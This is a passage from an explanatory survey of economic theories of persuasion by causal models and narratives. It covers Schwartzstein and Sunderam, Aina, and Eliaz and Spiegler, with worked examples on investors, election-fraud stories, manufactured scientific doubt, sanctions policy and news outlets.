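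Publishing both stories doesn't solve the problem. The story with 25% has a fit of only 40% for Pat, so he adopts the story meant for Oscar, which fits better, and doesn't invest.

The broker would succeed with the 25% story alone if Oscar's own model put the probability of a high year at 55% or less. More generally, Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that if the broker could persuade each investor separately, a single public message is enough to persuade both when they have the same prior or the same default model. The more the members of an audience differ in both their priors and their default models, the more a persuader gains from tailoring messages to individuals.

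### Exchanging interpretations with friends

People can also neutralise data by talking to each other, even when nobody is trying to persuade. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of networks, everyone sees the same data and starts with the same prior and default model. Each person may also think of one alternative model. They then hear their contacts' models and adopt the one that fits the data best.

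One of their examples, which builds on work by the economist Chiara Aina, concerns right-leaning voters before an election. They think each side has an even chance of winning, but that a left-wing victory has only a 25% chance of being fair. They therefore assign a probability of 12.5% to a fair left-wing victory and 37.5% to an unfair one. The left-wing candidate then wins, and officials find no evidence of fraud.

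In the example, the true model is that officials report no fraud after a left-wing victory only if the left won fairly, so its fit is 12.5%. Some voters instead think that officials would never report fraud after a left-wing victory, fair or not. This model has a fit of 50%, the highest possible if the winner is not in dispute. If the voters are well enough connected, it spreads to all of them. They return to their initial belief that a left-wing victory has a 25% chance of being fair, even though many had interpreted the result correctly at first.

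If everyone hears everyone else and is open to any model, beliefs return fully to the prior. People who talk only to the like-minded keep some of their initial reaction. Suppose the prior gives a right-wing policy an even chance of being the better one, and after some event, everyone who is at least 75% sure that it is better talks only to each other. They all end up at 75%, even those who started at 90%, because the belief in the group closest to the prior can be supported by the model that best fits the event. Their beliefs become more moderate but harder to change, because a rival interpretation now has to fit better than the best one in their network, and one outside argument often won't.

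Moderates are therefore a bigger obstacle than the opposite camp for someone who wants a group to change course. They can argue that the event was unsurprising and teaches little, and it is hard to find an explanation that fits the event better. A manager who mainly wants staff to agree should let everyone speak, but one who wants to change their minds should invite only people who support the change.

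Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite some evidence that fits this pattern. On StockTwits, a social network for investors, people who were optimistic about a company became less so after disappointing earnings but soon recovered their optimism. A 2020 study by Lin and Chung found that Twitter users who opposed gun control became more open to it after mass shootings and then slowly returned to their earlier views. We would also expect both results if people thought less about the news over time, so they don't show that better-fitting interpretations caused people to return to their earlier views.

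The muting effect can also fail when people consider only a few models. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, optimistic investors become more optimistic after comparing explanations. But their simulations suggest that comparing explanations still moves beliefs towards the prior on average.

### The order in which persuaders speak

When persuaders take turns, who has the advantage depends on the audience's rule for accepting a model. *Causal Persuasion* compares two such rules using the debate over whether trade unions raise wages. Union members tend to earn more, and unions present this as proof that membership raises wages. Critics reply that well-paid workers are more likely to unionise. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, workers switch sides whenever someone offers a model that fits the data better, so the last speaker has the advantage.

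In *Causal Persuasion*, a naive worker who has accepted the unions' story gives it up only if the data refute it. The critics' story fits the same correlation, so it doesn't change the worker's mind. New evidence against the unions' story comes from a 2004 study by DiNardo and Lee, which compared firms where a union narrowly won a vote with firms where it narrowly lost. Wages were about the same in both groups. If workers had known this from the start, the unions' story would not have persuaded them. The paper takes the order of speakers as given, so it doesn't explain who would choose to speak first.

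Persuaders can also offer stories before the data arrive, as politicians do before an election. A voter may then remember several stories and use whichever best fits the result. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, finds that the limits on what such a voter can come to believe are the same whether one persuader or several supplied the stories. Aina and Mojoli, in *Competing in Tailored Stories*, study competition between persuaders, such as brokers who each promote a different interpretation of the same firm's performance to clients.

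## Can a persuader succeed without knowing what the audience will see?

A persuader can succeed without knowing what the audience will see by offering several models in advance. People then adopt whichever of these models best fits what they see. Aina works out how far this method can move beliefs.

The broker who persuaded Pat chose his story after learning that the fund had a high year, but other persuaders know less. A politician campaigns before anyone counts the votes, and a financial adviser may not know what a client remembers about the stock market. Some persuaders also prefer to speak early, because voters may distrust a candidate who first claims that elections are rigged after losing one.

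### Fair if he wins, rigged if he loses

In Aina's main example, a politician named Bob wants voters to recognise him as president whatever result officials report. A voter recognises him if she is more than 50% sure that he is the rightful winner. Before the vote, she hears two models of the election:

- **Fair:** officials declare Bob the winner 99% of the time if he really won and 1% of the time if he didn't.
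- **Rigged against Bob:** officials declare him the winner only 1% of the time if he really won. If he didn't, they count at random and declare him the winner half the time.

A voter who had heard only the fair model would accept the reported result. If she began 70% sure that Bob was the rightful winner, a reported loss would cut her belief to 2%. With both models available, she adopts the one that fits the result better:

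| Initial belief in Bob | Reported result | Fit of fair model | Fit of rigged model | Final belief in Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Bob wins | 69.6% | 15.7% | 99.6% |
| 70% | Bob loses | 30.4% | 84.3% | 82.2% |
| 30% | Bob wins | 30.4% | 35.3% | 0.8% |
| 30% | Bob loses | 69.6% | 64.7% | 0.4% |

The voter who starts at 70% becomes surer of Bob whichever result officials announce. The voter who starts at 30% becomes almost certain that he is not the rightful winner, even when officials say he won. The conspiracy theory hurts Bob here, because under the fair model alone a reported win would have made her 98% sure of him. Voters always recognise Bob if their initial belief is above about one third and never do otherwise, so the conspiracy theory helps him only with people who already gave him a reasonable chance.

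### The limit on a set of beliefs

Suppose a persuader wants the audience to hold a particular belief after each possible outcome. Each of these beliefs has a maximum fit, which is one divided by its movement. Aina's main theorem is that some set of models can produce all the beliefs together exactly when

sum over all outcomes of (maximum fit of the belief wanted after that outcome) ≥ 1.

The theorem appears in the January 2024 version of the paper. *Causal Persuasion* cites a 2025 version, and Aina's CV still listed the paper as unpublished in 2026.

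Another of her examples, about a financial adviser, shows how to use the condition. His client thinks there is a 30% chance that the stock market will rise. She remembers its past performance as either good or bad, and he doesn't know which. Suppose he wants her to be 70% sure of a rise if her memories are good. This belief has a movement of 0.70/0.30 = 7/3, so its maximum fit is 3/7. The belief he wants after bad memories must then have a maximum fit of at least 4/7, which allows anything up to

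0.30 / (4/7) = 52.5%.

So he can make her more optimistic than she was at the start, whatever she remembers. He needs two models. Under one, the past is always good before a rise, and good 18% of the time before a fall. Under the other, the past is always bad before a rise, and bad 39% of the time before a fall. Both models give good memories a probability of 3/7 and bad memories 4/7, so they tie in either case, which is enough for the persuader.

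No one who applied Bayes' rule to a single model could hold both beliefs, because their weighted average would have to equal the prior, as it did for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, and any weighted average of 70% and 52.5% is above 30%. If the client used only the model in which good memories point to a rise, she would put the chance of a rise at 70% after good memories and 0% after bad ones. Those beliefs do average to the prior, since 3/7 × 70% + 4/7 × 0% = 30%.

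A Bayesian who kept both models in mind would obey the same rule, because weighting the models by their plausibility amounts to using one blended model. For example, if the voter who started at 70% had thought the fair and rigged models equally likely, she would have ended at 82% after a reported win and 61% after a reported loss. Aina also finds that the theorem's limit holds for people who lean towards the best-fitting model without fully adopting it, and for people who adopt it but react too little to the evidence.

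The proof uses the fact that any model's fits across all the outcomes add up to one, because one of the outcomes has to happen. Suppose the maximum fits of the desired beliefs added up to only 0.9. Then any model the persuader offered would fit at least one outcome better than the maximum fit of the belief he wanted after that outcome. If that outcome happened, people would adopt his model or one that fits even better, and neither could lead to the belief he wanted.

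If the maximum fits add up to one or more, the persuader can design a separate model for each outcome. Each model fits its own outcome as well as the desired belief permits, which leaves as little probability as possible for the other outcomes. He can then spread the remaining probability so that each outcome's own model fits it at least as well as any other model does.

### Who is easiest to persuade

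When there are two states and two outcomes, the easiest person to persuade is someone who thinks both states are equally likely. A belief that starts at 50% can at most double, so every possible belief has a maximum fit of at least one half, and the maximum fits for the two outcomes add up to at least one. The persuader can therefore produce any pair of beliefs, including certainty in the same state after both outcomes.

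The client who starts at 30% is harder to persuade. To make her certain of a rise after either outcome, the maximum fits would have to add up to at least one, but they total only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The highest belief the adviser can produce after both outcomes is 60%. If her memories could take three forms, he could reach 90% after all of them, and with four he could make her certain every time. More generally, a persuader can produce any beliefs if every state has a prior of at least one divided by the number of outcomes. More detailed news therefore helps him, because he can prepare a separate story for each possible outcome.

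The adviser can also invent an outcome. Suppose he convinces the client that the market's past might have been flat, though he knows that nobody remembers it that way. He then offers one model in which the past is always good before a rise and flat before a fall, and another in which it is always bad before a rise and flat before a fall. Under the first model, good memories prove that the market will rise, and under the second, bad memories do. He avoids the limit because both models give most of their probability to something that never happens. Aina proves that a single invented outcome removes the limit for any prior. But the audience has to believe that the outcome is possible. Someone who knew how often each outcome occurs, like the receiver in Ispano's theory, would reject both models.

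### What a default model changes

So far the audience has had no model of its own. If it has a default model, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's ceiling applies after each outcome. The ceiling on Pat's belief in the fund is 57% after a high year, as before, and 31% after a low one.

The broker can reach both figures with two stories told before the year begins, and he would gain nothing by waiting for the return. The default model's fits add up to one. If each desired belief has a maximum fit at least as high as the default's, the maximum fits must also add up to at least one, which is all the theorem requires. But with more than two outcomes, the broker can't always announce in advance the stories he would have told afterwards. One of them might fit another outcome so well that the audience would adopt it instead of the story meant for that outcome.

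Pat's default model still limits what the broker can make him believe. Without it, the broker could have made him certain after a high year that the fund was good, but Pat would then have put the chance of that at no more than 25% after a low year.

### What it is worth to know the audience's data

If someone had no default model, a persuader who knew what they had seen could lead them to any belief with a single story. Aina measures the value of this knowledge by how much more the persuader would gain with it.

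In the adviser example, clients bet on whether the market will rise or fall, and the adviser earns a commission on the money bet on a rise. The share of her money that each client bets on a rise equals the probability she gives it. If clients start out 70% sure of a rise, he needs only two crude stories, that the market repeats its past and that it reverses it. The first story fits better for clients who remember the market doing well, and the second for clients who remember it doing badly. Both groups then bet everything on a rise, so he would gain nothing by learning what they remember.

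The same stories backfire with clients who start at 30%, who become certain of a fall whatever they remember. The adviser does best by making those with bad memories certain of a rise. This uses up a fit of 30%, so he can get those with good memories to 0.30/0.70, or 43%. He expects 55% of clients to have bad memories and 45% to have good ones, so the average bet on a rise is

0.55 × 100% + 0.45 × 43% = 74%.

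If these clients had used the true model, the average would have been 32%. If he knew each client's memories, the average would be 100%. Without that knowledge he earns 74% of the largest commission he could earn, so the knowledge is worth the other 26%. (The paper gives the gap as 74%.) Aina suggests the same calculation for microtargeting, in which marketers use people's online data to show them different advertisements.

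### Contradictory propaganda

In 2016, Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation described modern Russian propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood", which sends out many messages through many channels without trying to make them consistent. In Aina's theory, the contradictions are useful because a propagandist who tells conflicting stories has one that fits whatever happens.

Two models conflict if every outcome that favours a claim under one counts against it under the other. With two states and two outcomes, any pair of conflicting models has a threshold like the one-third line in Bob's election. Whatever the outcome, people above the threshold become surer of the claim and people below it become less sure, so no outcome can bring the two groups closer together.

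She offers the American presidential election of 2020 as suggestive evidence. Donald Trump alleged well before the vote that his opponents could rig it, especially through postal ballots. In late October, 85% of Republicans expected him to win, and 73% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to. In polls analysed by Nathaniel Persily and Charles Stewart, about half of voters before the result trusted officials to count their own vote accurately, with Democrats 11 percentage points more trusting than Republicans. After the result, overall trust was unchanged but the gap had grown to 52 points. Republicans also trusted their own state's count much less where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won.

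These polls are consistent with the theory but could have other explanations. Supporters of losing candidates had doubted earlier elections too, though the gap was smaller, and Aina acknowledges that a proper test must account for wishful thinking. The Democrats' answers are harder to explain with the theory. In the theory, voters who doubt Bob adopt the rigged model when he wins, but Democrats trusted their state's count about as much where Trump had narrowly won as where he had narrowly lost. Aina suggests that they dismissed the fraud stories because these came mostly from the right. That may well be true, but it is an extra assumption, since the voters in her theory consider every model they hear.

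*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested the central prediction in an experiment where wishful thinking could play no part. Participants guessed which of two equally likely bags a coloured ball had come from. They saw two equally likely models of the bags' contents and the guess that each model implied. When the models conflicted, about half of the participants' pairs of guesses, one for a purple ball and one for an orange ball, moved towards the same bag for both colours. When the models agreed on which bag a colour made more likely, fewer than 10% did. Careless guessing would have produced similar figures in both cases.

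People can also prepare contradictory stories for themselves. Suppose a student is 70% sure that she has high ability and is about to get a grade that is right three times in four. A bad grade would lower her confidence to 44%. Today she thinks a demanding project is worth doing if she is at least 40% confident, but she knows that the effort will seem greater later and she will want 51%. A bad grade would therefore make her skip a project that she now thinks would still be worth doing. She can avoid this by staying open to the idea that grades are a coin toss. A bad grade is more likely under this idea than under the accurate model (50% against 40%), so she would believe the grade was a coin toss and stay 70% confident. A good grade is more likely under the accurate model (60% against 50%), so it would raise her confidence to 88%.

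### Manufactured doubt about science

Industries that want people to doubt a scientific finding usually face an audience whose default model is that scientists get things right. In Aina's example, everyone initially believes that studies find evidence of a danger 99% of the time if it is real and 1% of the time if it isn't. A lobby then claims that researchers set out to find danger, and that studies find evidence 50% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it isn't.

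Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that smoking causes cancer. If a study finds that it does, the default model would raise her belief to 98%. But this finding has a probability of only 30% under the default model, compared with 64% under the lobby's, so she adopts the lobby's model and her belief falls to 23%. The lobby's model has this effect on everyone who starts out less than about 58% sure of the danger, including people with no opinion.

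People who start out 70% sure of the danger react in the opposite way. They accept a study that finds a danger and become almost certain. If a study finds none, they adopt the lobby's model and their belief rises to 80%, when the default model would have cut it to 2%. The lobby has therefore made its opponents harder to persuade with evidence in its favour. That would hurt a company that wanted everyone to think smoking was safe, but it helps one that only wants the argument to continue. In 1969, a cigarette executive described doubt as "the means of establishing a controversy".

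## How can a causal story sell a policy that does nothing?

A causal story can make a useless policy look effective by linking accurate correlations with the wrong causal arrows. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, explain how this works and why such stories can last in public debate. Unlike Pat, the audience in their model has so much data that it never mistakes chance for a pattern, and it chooses the story that gives it the most hope, however badly that story fits the data.

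In one lever narrative, tariffs create manufacturing jobs by reducing imports from China. Trade restrictions tend to accompany low imports, and low imports tend to accompany high employment. But tariffs don't create jobs this way if imports and employment are correlated only because new technology affects both.

### From a causal graph to a belief

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the audience works out the strength of each effect from the data with the standard method for causal graphs, the Bayesian-network factorisation formula:

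P(all variables) = product, over all variables, of P(variable | its direct causes in the graph).

A variable with no causes in the graph contributes its overall frequency. Suppose *a* is the action, *y* the outcome and *x* a third variable. The two narratives then give

- lever (a → x → y): P(a) × P(x | a) × P(y | x)
- opportunity (a → y ← x): P(a) × P(x) × P(y | a, x)

Whatever the causes, the true joint probability of *a*, *x* and *y* is P(a) × P(x | a) × P(y | a, x). The lever narrative leaves *a* out of the last term, as if the outcome did not depend on the action once *x* is known. The opportunity narrative leaves *a* out of the middle term, as if *x* and the action were unrelated. The audience takes every term from accurate data, but the product is wrong if the omitted connection is real.

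To predict what an action will do, the audience averages over the values of *x*:

- lever: P(y | a) = sum over x of P(x | a) × P(y | x)
- opportunity: P(y | a) = sum over x of P(x) × P(y | a, x)

The error can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result about medical research that uses blood pressure as a stand-in for longevity. Suppose salt intake and longevity are uncorrelated, but a researcher assumes that salt affects blood pressure and that blood pressure affects longevity. If the three variables are jointly normal, this assumption can produce an apparent correlation between salt and longevity of up to 0.5. A researcher who can choose many intermediate variables and link them in a chain can bring the apparent correlation as close to 1 as they like.

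### Sanctions against a hostile regime

"A Model of Competing Narratives", a working paper by Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), gives a foreign-policy example. A country chooses between a hawkish policy of tough sanctions and a dovish policy towards a rival with a hostile regime. Its public hopes the regime will fall. In truth, the regime falls half the time under either policy. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives.

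Suppose the record contains 100 past episodes, 60 of them hawkish:

| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Falls | Weak | 30 |
| Hawkish | Survives | Strong | 30 |
| Dovish | Falls | Weak | 20 |
| Dovish | Survives | Weak | 20 |

Doves tell a lever story, in which sanctions strengthen nationalism and nationalism helps the regime survive. Nationalism was weak in 70 episodes, and the regime fell in 50 of them, or 71%. Nationalism was always weak under a dovish policy, so the story implies that such a policy brings the regime down 71% of the time. Under a hawkish policy, nationalism was weak only half the time, so the implied figure is 36%. The story misleads because the 70 episodes include every regime that fell, but only those surviving regimes that faced a dovish policy.

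Hawks use the same variable in an opportunity story. They treat nationalism as an outside condition and say that tough sanctions can bring down the regime when nationalism is weak. The regime fell in all 30 episodes that combined a hawkish policy with weak nationalism. Nationalism was weak in 70% of all episodes, so the story implies that a hawkish policy succeeds 70% of the time. But nationalism was weak in just half of the episodes with a hawkish policy, and in those it was weak only because the regime had fallen.

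The opportunity story gives a dovish policy a 35% chance of success. This figure is more fragile, because it depends on the chance of regime change when a dovish policy meets strong nationalism, a combination that never occurs in the record. Eliaz and Spiegler add a tiny amount of noise to the data so that every combination occurs, and they assume the regime always survives in this one. If the regime fell in half of these very rare cases, the story would give a dovish policy a 50% chance of success.

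### Choosing by hope

The public in this theory compares packages, each made up of a story and a policy. It prefers the package with the highest *anticipatory utility*, the satisfaction that people get now from expecting a good outcome. A policy is a number *d* between 0 and 1, the share of the time that the country acts hawkishly. The public's ideal, if it knew that policy had no effect on the regime, would be 0.5, and moving away from that ideal has a cost. The value of a package is therefore

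chance that the regime falls, according to the story, if the country follows policy d − k × (d − 0.5)²,

where *k* sets how costly departures from the ideal are.

Eliaz and Spiegler defend this assumption by pointing out that a single voter has almost no influence on policy, so she loses almost nothing by believing a comforting story. Economists had been making similar arguments about other beliefs since the 1980s. Nobody in this model supplies stories strategically, but Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) added news media that do.

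The record depends on how often the country has been hawkish, which depends on which packages the public has preferred. In equilibrium, every package that is ever popular must have the highest value available, and the policies in these packages must average out to the hawkish share in the record. In the sanctions example, that share is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Under the lever story, a dovish policy then has a 71% chance of success and a hawkish one 35%, and under the opportunity story these chances are reversed.

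With k = 1, doves want the country to be hawkish 32% of the time and hawks want 68%. Believers in either story expect the regime to fall with a probability of 59%. After subtracting a loss of 0.03, the public values each package at 0.56. The truth with the ideal policy is worth only 0.50, so both false stories beat it. The real chance that the regime falls is still 50%, so the public loses the 0.03 and gains nothing. For the country to be hawkish 59% of the time, the hawkish package has to prevail about 74% of the time.

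This two-camp outcome requires a cost *k* between about 0.35 and about 2.06. The lower limit, which the working paper requires, keeps the two policies between 0 and 1. The upper limit follows from the paper's equations. At higher costs, both camps' policies stay so close to 0.5 that no mixture of them averages 0.59, and only the hawkish camp remains. With *k* = 3, for example, the public permanently believes the opportunity story and settles on a policy of 0.56.

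### Why a story loses force as its policy spreads

Each story becomes less attractive as the country follows the policy it supports. The chance of regime change under each story varies with the hawkish share as follows:

| Hawkish share of the record | Lever story, dovish policy | Lever story, hawkish policy | Opportunity story, dovish policy | Opportunity story, hawkish policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
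| 20% | 56% | 28% | 45% | 90% |
| 59% | 71% | 35% | 35% | 71% |
| 80% | 83% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

When hawks have been in charge for a long time, most regimes that survived did so under sanctions and amid strong nationalism. Few of the regimes that faced weak nationalism survived, so weak nationalism looks like a very reliable way to bring a regime down, and the doves' story becomes more persuasive. Weak nationalism has also become rarer, so the opportunity that hawks want to exploit seems to come up less often. After a long dovish period, the opposite happens. The public therefore starts to prefer the dovish package when the hawkish share rises above 0.59, and the hawkish package when it falls below that level.

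The same process can let a false story persist alongside a true one. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate it with face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the true story, masks reduce transmission, and in the false one, they do nothing. If nearly everyone believes the true story, most people wear masks and cases are low. The false story then becomes attractive because it implies that people could stop wearing masks and cases would stay low. Once people stop, cases rise, and the true story becomes attractive again because it offers an easy way to reduce them. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) found that people switched repeatedly between these beliefs during the pandemic, and fitted a version of Eliaz and Spiegler's model to the pattern. The switches followed changes in perceived risk and exposure to conflicting information, so they may have had causes other than hope.

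The two camps in the theory can represent either groups of people who disagree at the same time or a single public whose mood alternates. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer the second interpretation. Their model has one representative person, who in equilibrium finds both packages equally attractive. It therefore explains why two opposed stories both remain popular better than why the same people stay loyal to one of them for decades.

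### When stories may not misdescribe the present

The public could easily notice that the opportunity story overstates how often existing policy succeeds. It implies that the policies followed in the 100 recorded episodes should have brought the regime down 56% of the time (0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 35%), but the regime fell 50% of the time. The lever story exaggerates what would happen if the country became more dovish, but it correctly implies a 50% average under existing policy.

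Eliaz and Spiegler think people are less likely to accept a story that misdescribes the status quo, because they can check it against experience. If this rules out the opportunity story, the sanctions example has no hawkish camp. With k = 1, the public spends half its time at the ideal policy of 0.5, correctly believing that sanctions make no difference, and the other half at 0.34, believing the doves' lever story.

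They rule out such stories in general by allowing only *perfect* graphs, in which any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. The lever graph is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. The opportunity graph is not perfect, because policy and nationalism both affect the regime but have no arrow between them. A story with a perfect graph always gives the correct average result for the policy mix the country has actually followed, whatever the data.

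The polarisation theorem applies to perfect graphs under two further conditions:

- Some available story always makes the action appear to affect the outcome.
- For every third variable that storytellers can use, they can also use its mirror image, which relates to hawkish policy as the original relates to dovish policy.

In the sanctions example, the mirror image of nationalism would be an economy that is strong only when the country both avoids sanctions and the regime survives. Hawks could then say that sanctions weaken the economy and that a weak economy brings the regime down.

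Under these conditions, every equilibrium contains exactly two policies, one on each side of the ideal. When false stories are available, the public never chooses the ideal policy, which it would always choose if it knew that the action had no effect.

The proof first shows that one policy can't remain the only popular one. If it did, it would be the status quo, and no allowed story could exaggerate its results. If that policy differed from the ideal, the public would do better with the truth and the ideal policy, since it would expect the same outcome without the loss from departing from the ideal. If it were the ideal, there would be a story in which moving slightly towards one of the actions improves the outcome. The loss from a very small move is negligible compared with the expected gain, so the public would move.

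There can't be three policies either. On each side of the status quo, under the most hopeful story, the expected benefit rises linearly with distance from the status quo while the cost rises at an increasing rate, so each side has only one best policy. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that this argument doesn't depend on causal graphs. Any kind of false belief would split the public in the same way if it could favour either action and had to leave the status quo undistorted.

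### Choosing the third variable

Causal graphs matter more for predicting which stories people will tell. Suppose storytellers can choose any one variable to add to the action and the outcome, but their stories cannot misdescribe the status quo. Both camps then tell lever stories, but about different variables. The best variable for a camp takes one particular value whenever the outcome is good or the country takes the camp's preferred action. Nationalism is such a variable for the doves if it is weak whenever the policy is dovish or the regime falls.

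In the tariff debate, protectionists would talk about imports from China, because imports are low both when trade restrictions are in force and when manufacturing employment is high. Free traders would talk about something like industrial exports. If the good outcome happens half the time and the country has taken each action equally often, the best lever story makes a useless action appear to double the chance of success, from 33% to 67%. With k = 1 and an ideal policy of 0.5, the two camps would choose policies of one third and two thirds.

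The average policy in this setting leans towards the centre. If the public's ideal were 0.7, the long-run average would lie between 0.5 and 0.7. False stories would therefore move the average policy away from the ideal, as well as making policy swing.

A longer story can be a simple chain in which each event causes the next. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that such a chain can produce any belief about the action's effect that a perfect graph can, without using more variables. The chain may need different variables, so this holds only if storytellers have enough variables to choose from.

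If opportunity stories are allowed again and departures from the ideal carry only a small penalty, both camps switch to opportunity stories, which allow more exaggeration. In the balanced case, the best opportunity story gives the favoured action a 75% chance of success, compared with 67% for the best lever story. The policies move almost to the extremes of 0 and 1. Each camp also uses the variable that its opponents would have used in a lever story, so two camps that talk about the same facts may still disagree completely about what causes what. In the sanctions example, hawks and doves both use nationalism.

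### Each story's data refute the other

One objection is that the public in the sanctions example already has the evidence against both stories. In the lever story, policy affects the regime only through nationalism, so policy should make no difference when nationalism is weak. But in the hawks' own figures, the regime fell in all 30 hawkish episodes with weak nationalism and in only 20 of the 40 dovish ones. The opportunity story requires nationalism to be unrelated to policy, but in the doves' figures it was strong in 30 of 60 hawkish episodes and in none of the 40 dovish ones.

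An even simpler test is to compare the two policies directly. The regime fell in 30 of 60 hawkish episodes and 20 of 40 dovish ones, half in both cases. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the public never makes this comparison, because it looks only at the statistics each storyteller mentions.

They accept that a more active public would notice the contradiction and might respond by distrusting all stories and looking for a more scientific method. But they think people could just as naturally conclude that "all narratives are wrong" and keep the one that makes them feel hopeful, especially in politics, where an individual loses so little by being wrong. They also note that the two camps could avoid refuting each other by using different variables that happen to follow the same pattern, because the hawks' figures would then not cover the doves' variable. A direct comparison of the two policies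 would still expose both stories, so this defence also works only if the public doesn't make that comparison.

People are better at this kind of checking than the theory assumes, at least when they have the data. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) had participants choose between two advisers with conflicting causal models and let them look up the real correlations. About three fifths consistently rejected models that contradicted the data. They did so by checking whether a correlation existed at all, and the same check would be enough to reject the two sanctions stories. However, voters seldom have such clean data, and they may have to get their statistics from the people telling the stories.

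### Hope or fit

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver would treat the sanctions stories differently, because he chooses the story that fits the data best. For the record of 100 episodes, the lever story makes the data about 200 times as probable as the opportunity story does, so he would side with the doves if he heard only these two. But a third story, in which policy and the regime's fate both affect nationalism and policy has no effect on the regime, reproduces every figure in the record. It makes the data more than a million times as probable as the lever story does, so he would adopt it as soon as somebody proposed it. The public in Eliaz and Spiegler's theory would find this third story disappointing.

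Competition also works differently in the two theories. When receivers choose the model that best fits the data and are open to any model, opposed persuaders bring them back to the beliefs they held before seeing the data. When people choose the most hopeful story, competition can keep two opposed false beliefs popular indefinitely. More data can't settle the dispute, because the public already knows exactly every correlation in its preferred story.

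Laboratory evidence so far favours the view that people adopt the model that best fits the data, rather than the one with the highest promised payoff. Aina and Schneider found that the most common way of updating beliefs was to give full weight to the best-fitting model. When Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the data that would have let participants reject a model, two thirds chose to avoid the worst possible outcome. The other third chose the model with the highest promised payoff, as Eliaz and Spiegler assume, but this share fell to a tenth when the experimenters presented the payoffs differently. In Kendall and Charles's experiment on chain and collider stories, people who heard two conflicting stories tended to choose actions in between.

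These experiments paid participants according to their own choices, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's argument for hope assumes that a voter's choice has almost no effect on what happens to her. Ambuehl and Thysen found that tripling the stakes made no difference to how well people used the data. A closer test of the theory would reduce the stakes almost to zero, for example by having a large group vote on a policy so that no single vote was likely to matter.

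## Who gains from supplying political and media narratives?

News outlets can gain an audience by supplying false stories, and politicians can win office by doing so. Nobody profited from supplying the stories in the sanctions example, but economists and political scientists have since studied suppliers with their own aims. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that applications of wrong causal models have remained largely theoretical, because economists only recently began to study such models empirically.

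### A news outlet that supplies hope

*News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026) models a news outlet that chooses how accurately to report current conditions and which story to tell about what causes success. The outlet wants people to keep reading, and people read whatever makes them most hopeful.

In the main example, entrepreneurs decide whether to develop a new product. Being first to market pays only if there is demand for the product, but demand also attracts competitors. Suppose that developing a product costs $200,000, that being first with a product people want earns $1 million, and that half of all products have demand. An entrepreneur who goes ahead has a 45% chance of being first if there is demand and a 90% chance if there isn't.

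An honest outlet reports demand accurately and explains that success depends on both effort and the market. Of 200 entrepreneurs, the 100 whose products have demand go ahead, and 45 of them are first. Before reading the report on their own product, entrepreneurs expect to gain $125,000 on average.

Now suppose the outlet also reports demand for half of the products that have none, and tells readers that being first depends only on whether they try. 150 entrepreneurs go ahead. Of the 100 with demand, 45 are first, and so are 45 of the 50 without it. In total, 90 of the 150 are first, or 60%. Readers know that favourable reports are right two thirds of the time, so they put their chance of earning the $1 million at 2/3 × 60% = 40%. The true chance is 45 out of 150, or 30%, because half of those who are first have products that nobody wants.

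| Story | Reports | Gain readers expect | Gain they really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| True | Biased | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| False | Accurate | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| False | Biased | $150,000 | $75,000 |

The outlet needs both the false story and the biased reports. If its reports are accurate, only entrepreneurs with demand go ahead, and the false story leads them to estimate their chance of being first correctly, at 45%. If its story is true, readers correctly allow for the bias, and the extra favourable reports only lead some of them to waste money. With these figures, readers are most hopeful when the outlet misreports exactly half of the products without demand. More false reports would raise the apparent success rate but make favourable reports less believable.

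The deception works because entrepreneurs are less likely to be first when there is demand. Eliaz and Spiegler show that if demand made entrepreneurs more likely to be first, no outlet could make an audience of identical readers more hopeful than an honest outlet does.

### Different stories for different readers

False stories are harder to avoid when readers differ. Suppose entrepreneurs' costs are spread evenly from zero to $1 million, and those who go ahead have a 50% chance of being first if there is demand and are certain to be first if there isn't. A single platform controls which outlets people can read and wants its whole audience to be as hopeful as possible. It does best with two outlets, neither of which gives any information about demand. One always reports demand and says that being first depends only on trying. The other says that nothing readers do makes any difference.

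Entrepreneurs whose costs are below 3/11 of $1 million, about $273,000, follow the first outlet and always go ahead. They are first 75% of the time, and they know that half of all products have demand. An entrepreneur with a cost of *c* (in millions of dollars) therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 0.75 − c. Everyone else follows the second outlet and never develops anything. They see that 3/11 × 75%, or about 20%, of all entrepreneurs are first, and they think they have the same chance. The dividing line is the cost at which both outlets offer equal hope:

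0.5 × 0.75 − c = 0.5 × 0.75 × 3/11, so c = 3/11.

The people who stay out can be hopeful only because others go ahead and sometimes succeed. Both groups would do better with the truth, because everyone with a cost below $500,000 would then go ahead whenever there was demand and stay out otherwise.

If anyone could open an outlet, competition would make the reports accurate but would not remove the false stories. In this example, people with costs below $333,000 would learn the truth, while everyone else would believe that only the market matters and stay out. Competition would help some people here and hurt nobody, but Eliaz and Spiegler find other cases where it leaves some readers worse off.

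In this theory, people who start businesses use the same statistics as those who don't, and both groups know equally little about demand, but they hold opposite beliefs about the value of effort. A difference in costs could explain why only some people start businesses, but not why the two groups disagree about effort. If some people had better information, the groups would disagree about demand instead.

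No study seems to have directly tested whether outlets combine false stories and biased reports in this way. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1990 study in which Shanto Iyengar found that people who saw news reports about individual poor people tended to blame the poor for poverty, while those who saw reports about national trends tended to blame the government or society. News can therefore change what people blame for a problem, but the study doesn't show that outlets choose causes to make people hopeful. Other studies have found that people prefer news that confirms what they already believe. A pessimist with this preference would choose gloomy news, whereas the theory predicts that she would choose a hopeful story if one were available.

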